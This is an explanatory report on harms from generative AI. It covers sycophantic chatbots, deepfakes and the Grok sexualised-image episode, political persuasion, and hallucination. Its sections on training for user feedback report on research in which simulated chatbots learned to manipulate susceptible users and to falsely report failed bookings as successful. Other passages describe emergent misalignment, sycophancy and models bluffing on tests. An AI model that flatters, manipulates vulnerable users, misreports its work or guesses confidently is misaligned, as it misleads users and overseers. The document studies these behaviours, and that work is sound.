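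These rates exclude neutral or ambiguous answers. For a typical model, only 885 of the answers to the 3,027 general advice questions clearly took a side and were counted. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the tests took place between March and August 2025. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the other commercial models in the study, so its results are a poor guide to how sycophantic any current chatbot is.

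The *Science* paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 25% higher on how right they had been than people who had talked to the other. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated the chatbot's quality higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

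Cheng and colleagues' study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the gap between the groups could come from the approving version making people stubborn, the disapproving version making them contrite, or both. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that the disapproving chatbot may account for some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

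Another of Cheng's experiments bears on whether the harm is new. Participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to a person. People trusted the reply more if they thought it came from a person, but approval had about the same effect on their judgement either way. Flattery from a friend would therefore probably have misled them just as much. Chatbots make flattery easier to get, because they endorse users more often than people do and are available at any hour.

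### Loneliness and dependence

Because a harm that builds up over months would not appear in a single conversation, Ibrahim and her co-authors also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot at all. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers picked because uncritical agreement could do damage.

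People who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 and 5.70 respectively on a seven-point scale. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. The effects are small, and the researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties, so any harm may be mild and widespread.

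An earlier and better-known trial is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

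The differences between the groups were tiny. After adjusting for how long people talked, those who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones, but also less dependent. These results don't fit the idea that a chatbot does more harm the more human it seems.

The finding that drew most attention was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers had not assigned anyone to use it for longer, so this is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people whose social lives are getting worse may turn to a chatbot. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that the trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent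 with other people both fell slightly across the trial as a whole, but a change of season could have caused either. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

Studies of people who already use AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, come closer to capturing heavy use but lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and links sustained companionship to less contact with other people, and less contact to lower well-being. It found almost no direct connection. Among people who kept using a social chatbot, the direct association between how intensively they used it at first and their later well-being was 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.11 to 0.11. The indirect route is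 plausible, but a survey can't rule out that something else, such as a divorce, reduced both contact and well-being.

Averages may also be misleading. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated tools to analyse more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

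### Chatbots that exploit only a few users

Training on users' approval could in theory produce a chatbot that treats most people well and exploits the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training small open models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B, to earn thumbs-up ratings from another LLM that played the user.

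In one setting, simulated users described a temptation such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most gave good ratings to responsible advice, but 2% gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Each user's background information contained hints of which type they were. After training, the chatbot encouraged the susceptible users to give in and continued to give everyone else sound advice. In another setting, users couldn't see that a booking had failed, and training produced a chatbot that told them it had succeeded.

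The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the resulting chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of their trips. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests did not include the kind of user who triggered the manipulation.

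No real people took part in the study, and the researchers set how often users would reward bad advice. The study therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often commercial chatbots behave this way. Its explanation of why users' ratings are riskier than those of paid raters is still convincing. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training can only teach it what works on raters in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in their messages, and training on their clicks can teach the chatbot to link those details to what pleases them. OpenAI's April update used such clicks, though nothing published suggests that it led the model to single out vulnerable people.

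### Delusions and suicidal thoughts

The most serious allegation against chatbots is that they worsen psychosis or encourage suicide, and families have sued over it. A chatbot could strengthen a delusion over the course of a conversation. A user mentions a strange suspicion, the chatbot responds as if it were plausible, and the user returns to it with more confidence. Because the whole conversation is part of the prompt for the next answer, a chatbot trained towards agreement has a more definite belief to agree with each time. Researchers can't ethically test this by assigning people at risk of psychosis to a flattering chatbot, and most of the public evidence consists of individual cases.

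OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some idea of how many people might be exposed. The company estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring, so the first two percentages would come to 350,000 and 750,000 people.

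OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false alarms, the same problem moderation has with rare violations. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, mistakes would make up about 70% of the 0.07% of users flagged. It may also miss people whose messages give no clear sign.

Even perfect counts could not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. People had psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and some who have them now will tell a chatbot. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to the number, researchers would need to know how often the same people would have fallen ill without it. The counts do show that a great many people in crisis are reading answers shaped by OpenAI's training, so the quality of those answers matters whatever caused the crisis.

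OpenAI found that it could considerably improve its model's responses in mental health conversations. It worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good responses and retrained the model accordingly. In a set of deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, automated graders judged 92% of the new version's answers acceptable, compared with 27% for the version released in August. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. All of these figures measure answers against OpenAI's own standard, and the company has not reported whether users were any safer afterwards.

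### An old objective with new abilities

Those who see chatbots as a continuation of social media can point to the objective, which companies have pursued for years and some chatbot developers adopted almost unchanged. They can also point to how quickly OpenAI improved. The company raised its score from 27% to 92% within about ten weeks of releasing the earlier version, which suggests that much of the problem lay in what it had chosen to work on. OpenAI has said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was not a primary focus before the April episode.

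Their opponents can reply that a chatbot, unlike a feed, writes the content itself, addresses one person, remembers what they said, and can respond when they are in danger. The evidence for these differences varies a good deal.

The best-supported difference between chatbots and feeds is that chatbots write their own content. Cheng and colleagues found models endorsing behaviour that a whole forum had condemned, and the GPT-4o update spread a new style of flattery to hundreds of millions of people's conversations in two days. A feed can change what people see just as fast, but it can only show material that somebody has already posted.

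Feeds also treat each user individually, so the second difference is one of degree. Still, a chatbot's answers seem to affect people partly because they feel personal. In the three-week trial, people's sense that the chatbot understood them accounted statistically for more than half of their shift towards asking it for advice. This can't prove that feeling understood caused the shift, because the researchers didn't vary that feeling separately. The evidence for a more alarming possibility, that chatbots exploit the most susceptible users, comes from simulations.

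The evidence for memory's role is the weakest. OpenAI wrote that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every conversation, and people still felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went by. A chatbot with a long memory might strengthen that effect, but their trial couldn't test this.

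A chatbot can respond to a person in crisis, and its response can help or harm them. A feed can display a helpline number next to a post about suicide, but it can't answer the person who wrote it. A bad answer from a chatbot is therefore a different kind of failure from a badly ranked post, but the chatbot also gives its company a chance to help that no ranking system offers. OpenAI's tests are good evidence that training changes what a chatbot tells people in distress, but they provide no evidence about what those people do next.

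None of these studies compares companies that answer to an outside authority with companies that don't, so they can't establish how much of the harm comes from a lack of accountability. They do identify two obstacles that even a conscientious developer would face.

One is technical. Shapira and his co-authors show that a developer could stop preference training from increasing sycophancy by reducing the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. But the developer would need software that reliably detects such agreement, which can be as subtle as leaving out an objection. Training would also favour whatever forms of agreement the detector missed, much as it led the filtered booking chatbot to another way of avoiding bad ratings.

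The other obstacle is that many people prefer sycophantic chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that its advice was the most useful. Nearly half chose one of the alternatives, so a more candid chatbot would have customers. But a company that removed the flattery could still lose users to a competitor that kept it. Making each company answer for its own decisions would not remove that pressure unless its competitors faced the same demands.

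## What cheap synthetic images, voices and text changed

Generative AI can harm people who never chose to use it, as well as those who get bad advice from a flattering chatbot. Somebody can clone a politician's voice or make a fake nude from a neighbour's holiday photo. People faked recordings and photographs long before generative AI, so the dispute is about whether making fakes cheap and easy to produce changed the harm they do.

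### From making a fake to harming someone

Before a fake can hurt anyone, someone needs the money and skill to make it well, it has to reach an audience, and usually the audience has to believe it. Generative AI has lowered the cost and the skill needed, but this adds to the harm only where a lack of money or skill was holding people back.

Suppose a propaganda group writes 100 false stories a month and five catch on, because readers have time and interest for only about five. If software lets the group write 10,000 stories, about five may still catch on. Now suppose 100 people want to humiliate a former partner with a fake nude picture, but only two can edit photos well enough. An app that makes the picture for them could raise the number of victims from two to 100. One picture sent to a few acquaintances is enough to humiliate someone, even if they all know it is fake.

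### Political deception

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. After that year's elections had tested such fears, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case of AI use that *WIRED* magazine had collected from elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024).

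In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For instance, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that hiring editors, actors or impersonators to make something similar would have cost a few hundred dollars at most in each of the other 39 cases.

Many political fakes were made without AI. Someone cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the 2024 American election, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated ones.

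The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have made the same recording. Rules against deceptive automated calls were already in force, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million.

Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates show that each deception was possible without AI, but not that people would have made as many. At a few hundred dollars each, a thousand different videos would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the extra fakes don't matter because demand limits their effect. They say successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, and more of it competes for the same attention.

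Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had set out the demand argument in more detail in *Misinformation reloaded?*. False stories were already abundant and free, yet the average internet user read very few of them, while a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions read most. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere online but more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that supply doesn't limit their popularity. Better fakes also have little effect on people who never see them. Simon and his co-authors cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media.

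This argument treats distribution as a fixed limit, which may be a weakness. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *AI and the Evolution of Social Media*, argue that AI makes falsehoods easier to spread as well as to produce, because automated accounts can share each other's posts. They cite a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to run on ChatGPT. But an account that only other bots follow reaches no voters unless a platform's ranking system promotes its posts.

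Cheap synthetic media could also let politicians dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated, an effect known as the "liar's dividend". Kapoor and Narayanan count this among the real dangers. Simon and his co-authors reply that the tactic doesn't depend on generative AI, since Donald Trump was already questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017.

Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that there is too little data to support either alarm or reassurance. Lists of known deepfakes leave out any that nobody recognised, and their lengths can differ widely. The German Marshall Fund's list for the 2024 elections had 133 entries, many more than *WIRED*'s, although it also began a few months earlier.

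Evidence from elections since then is patchier. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. The same month, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video of a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, speaking words that the real Schumer had said to a reporter. A small label disclosed the use of AI.

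Open use of this kind seems to be common. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because deception carries legal and reputational risks. Whether the material spreads depends heavily on its social context. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (April 2026) described a flood of synthetic political content in the United States and reported that most state laws on the subject require only that political actors disclose their use of AI. Such laws would not address anonymous forgers or labelled videos that still leave a false impression.

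None of this shows that a deepfake has changed the result of an election. But a small effect in a close race would be very hard to detect, so the continuity claim about elections is based on a lack of evidence for large effects.

### Sexual images from 2017 to the nudify apps

Both sceptical papers make an exception for sexual images. Simon and his co-authors warn that excessive alarm about misinformation could draw attention away from non-consensual pornography, which harms women even when it doesn't spread widely.

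Fake nudes of celebrities circulated online for years before machine learning, but making a convincing one took skill and patience. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. The method required many images of the target, which made famous women the easiest victims. By June 2019 an app called DeepNude could produce a fake nude from a single photograph of a clothed woman. Its developer withdrew it within days of the first publicity, but copies remained and other people made similar apps.

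The security firm Sensity found that by July 2020, users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. Three years later, the research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors in one month to 34 websites that offered to "nudify" photographs. Most of the targets were now private individuals.

| | What the maker needed | How the image reached others |
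|---|---|---|
| Face swap, 2017 | Many images of the target, hours of computing and some technical skill | The maker uploaded it |
| Nudify app, from 2019 | One photograph and sometimes a fee | The maker sent or uploaded it |
| Grok on X, December 2025 | A one-line request | Grok's own account posted it publicly |

### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph, including one somebody else had posted. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and users made large numbers of requests to undress women and children.

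*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to classify them as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

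The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, included men and children in its estimate, which covered 11 days. It used an AI tool to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the tool classified 12,995 as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to more than 23,000. Given sampling error alone, the number of sexualised images of children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

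These figures don't measure victims or crimes. CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear. As Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, CCDH also didn't look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures Grok generated from text alone. Even if only one in ten of the 3 million showed a real person who hadn't agreed to it, Grok would have produced 300,000 such images in 11 days. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for this material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

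*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. One employee who worked on the image generator estimated that since the spring it had fulfilled about 90% of requests to undress someone. Meanwhile, Musk was promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. A CNN report carried by KEYT cited a source who said Musk had resisted guardrails for Grok.

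X's existing protection against child abuse images also failed for a technical reason. It relied mainly on matching uploads to known images, which can't catch a picture that Grok has just made. But xAI could have made Grok refuse requests for such images, as the largest AI companies generally do with their image tools.

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's X account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, according to DW, X announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal. Users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's separate app and website. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues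 Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content remained on the platform.

Musk said that he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok, and that the company immediately fixed any fault that users exposed with adversarial prompts. But users usually needed only a plain request.

The episode is some of the best evidence for the institutional claim. Rival companies had comparable technology and stricter limits, and none of their products caused anything similar. Users had been asking Grok to undress people for months, but the number of images jumped fourteenfold after Musk's post and fell when X restricted access. The company could therefore have prevented most of this harm with the technology it had.

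It was also easy to find out who was responsible. A hotel guest can't reach the executive who cut the cleaning staff, but people knew who ran xAI, and many complained to him publicly. Ignoring them had no quick consequences. The company even benefited in the short term, as average daily downloads of the Grok app rose by 72% in January compared with the same period in December.

European law already required X to assess the risks of its service. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and had not finished it by early December, when an EU ban on nudification apps took effect.

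Stricter rules at xAI would not have stopped everyone, because people who want such images can use other tools. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh describes posts on X that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Anyone can also run a downloaded image model on a home computer, where no company can refuse the request.

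### Counting AI-made child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, publishes the longest-running figures on AI-made images of this abuse. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

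Video has grown even faster. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that the charity found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. It gives the increase as 26,362%, which implies 13 videos the year before. The percentage is large because the starting number was tiny, but going from 13 videos to thousands in one year is still a real change in what people can make.

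The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) shows that images and videos together rose by only 14% in 2025, to 8,029. If the charity counted the same way each year, the number of still images must have fallen in 2025 before rising again, so some of the 40% increase may be a recovery from a low year. The figures are also a minimum, because they depend on where analysts look and what people report to them. They can't be compared with CCDH's 23,000, because the IWF counts only images that meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse.

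Reports from children themselves come closer to measuring injury. Under-18s in Britain can ask a service called Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counted 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed an image was fake, against 397 in the whole of 2025. IWF analysts confirmed the material was illegal in 268 of the 2026 reports and 221 of the 2025 reports. The service only began asking about fakes in 2025, and some of the images may have been made with ordinary photo editing. Even so, the rate of reports roughly doubled, and each one came from a child who knew of an image and was frightened enough to seek help.

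### Persuasion by conversation

Generative AI can also persuade people without faking anything. In their 2023 paper, Simon and his co-authors set aside the possibility that chatbots would form relationships with people and then mislead them as "entirely speculative". They expected the effects of political advertising to stay small, with or without AI, because persuasion is difficult. Two large sets of experiments have since tested how well chatbots can persuade people in political conversations.

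In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 presidential election. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

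In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier studies had measured for American campaign adverts. A model that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but according to a summary of the paper, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

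*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*) examined what makes a model persuasive by having nearly 77,000 British adults talk with 19 LLMs about 707 political issues. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that a tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect. Two other changes mattered more: training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and instructing it to use a particular strategy raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little, which supports what Simon and his co-authors said about personalised messages.

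The most successful strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Combining the methods that worked best raised the average shift from 9.4 points to 15.9. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had instructed them to be truthful. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots were equally persuasive whether or not their claims were true.

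Neither study shows that inaccuracy is necessary for persuasion. A model that produces dozens of claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. Some of the same researchers have used similar conversations to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, so persuasion by AI can correct false beliefs as well as spread them.

### From paid participants to actual voters

The people in these experiments agreed to take part and were paid for finishing. As Nature Asia (2025) notes, those in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so its effect in a real campaign is unclear. Voters who didn't know might be less guarded, but they might also close the window after one message.

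Suppose, using invented figures, that half the voters a campaign can reach watch its advert, which moves each viewer by one point. Only one in a hundred talk to its chatbot, which moves each user by four points. The advert then moves the average voter by 0.5 points and the chatbot by 0.04, so the advert has more than twelve times the total effect, even though it has a smaller effect on each person.

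Human canvassers have always argued with voters one at a time, but their time is expensive. A million six-minute conversations would take them 100,000 hours, while a model can hold thousands at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that the model may also be more persuasive. The paper's references include a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a sign that the political industry is already interested. Generative AI has therefore removed the limit that canvassers' time put on this kind of persuasion, though it still depends on voters being willing to talk, which AI has mostly not changed.

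That second limit disappears when voters start the conversation. Many people already ask chatbots about the news, so a chatbot biased towards one candidate would not have to attract an audience. The company running it would control both the argument and the access to voters, which no advertiser or canvassing team has had. Nobody has shown that a major company has used a chatbot this way during an election, and an outsider would struggle to detect a slight bias spread over millions of private conversations.

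### Old and new harms compared

| Harm | What held it back before | What the evidence shows since | Claim with the most support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political fakes | Limited attention, and people's reluctance to believe what doesn't suit them | More synthetic material, but no proven effect on a result | Continuity |
| Fake sexual images | The skill and effort needed to make them | Far more makers and victims | Amplification, and partly novelty |
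| Political conversation | The cost of canvassers, and voters' willingness to talk | Larger effects than adverts in experiments, unknown effects in campaigns | Amplification, if voters take part |

The harm done by fake sexual images is partly old, since someone skilled with photo-editing software could already use them to humiliate or blackmail an enemy in the 1990s. But private people were fairly safe, because few people had the skill and were willing to take the trouble. Now anyone whose face appears in a school photograph can become a victim, even if they are careful about what pictures they take of themselves.

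The difference also affects how to prevent the harm. Matching against known images misses new ones, so the most effective place to stop new images is the tool that makes them. The same measure would do much less against political fakes, because a forger could go back to cutting the word "not" out of a genuine speech.

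## Errors and actions that nobody at the company chose

In the Grok case, users asked for the images and xAI let the tool produce them. In other failures, neither the user nor the developer wants the result, as when a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and gets court cases that never existed. The institutional claim is weakest for failures like this, because it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a decision that nobody made. Its defenders reply that somebody still chose how to grade the model, where to deploy it and who would monitor it.

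### Why models invent facts

Developers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. This works well for spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the model can't distinguish the true date from the other 364. Sentences about birthdays usually contain a date, though, so the model produces one. The researchers asked an open model for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

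Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model would make factual errors even if its training text contained none. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the share the model gets wrong should be at least about as large as the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. The share that appears once matters because it indicates how many other facts the text leaves out.

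Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others.

| What the model does when unsure | Score if wrong answers cost nothing | Score if each wrong answer costs a point |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 64 | 28 |
| Says "I don't know" | 60 | 60 |

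Under the first scoring rule, the model that bluffs ranks higher. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With a penalty of nine points, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. A moderation threshold also depends on how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other.

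Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". They also argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to the common view. A program that answered only from a fixed list and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though few people would find it useful.

People wrote those scoring rules, which gives the institutional claim some support. But no single company controls the tests. A developer that trained its model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain would fall in the rankings unless the tests changed for everyone, much as a company that removed flattery could lose users to a competitor that kept it.

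### How often it happens

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests them on difficult factual questions, which they may decline to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The test's main index adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, and Fable 5.1's index of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two times in three. The questions are hard, so people will see fewer errors in everyday use.

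Other models guess much less. In Artificial Analysis (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to 28% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was more than three times as high. Haiku answered fewer questions correctly than the leading models of the time, but it was better at declining when it didn't have the answer. Companies using similar technology have thus produced models that guess at very different rates, which suggests that much depends on what the companies train for.

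The best public record of the consequences comes from the courts. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since built a database of similar cases, which contained 2,334 in late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database misses fabrications that nobody noticed.

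The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models, but part of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. The figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 at the end of December. Charlotin must have found more than 200 older cases since then, and he may still find more from this summer.

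Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts, given how few cases there are. Most involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer, and who would struggle to spot a fake precedent. Decision-makers have also relied on fake authorities. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award for this reason.

Anyone can catch an invented case by looking it up, and Hicks describes free tools for this. Connecting the model to a database of real cases helps less than one might expect. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools of this kind still hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. Those tools have probably improved since.

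An older legal search engine could miss a case or put a useless one at the top, but it couldn't make one up. Some software did produce false information before LLMs, such as Horizon, which reported shortfalls that never happened and led to people going to prison. Those false figures came from bugs that an engineer could find and correct one by one. A language model can make up a precedent while working exactly as its training shaped it, so there is no faulty line of code to repair.

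### Training that spreads

Developers can predict roughly where a model will invent facts, because it does so on subjects its training text covers little. They have much more trouble predicting how training a model on one subject will affect its behaviour on others.

The best-known example comes from experiments by Betley and colleagues, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. They took models that already had safety training, including GPT-4o, and trained them further on code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to a minority of questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

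Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational, for instance because the user wanted it for a lesson. The change therefore depended on examples in which an assistant gave people unsafe code without a good reason, and not just on the flawed code.

Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice and on examples of cheating on tasks, according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). Some have found features inside the models that correspond to a persona and help to cause the change. One explanation is that training gives a model a generally bad character more easily than it teaches one narrow bad habit. In one case, even harmless training material, outdated names for birds, changed the identity a model seemed to adopt.

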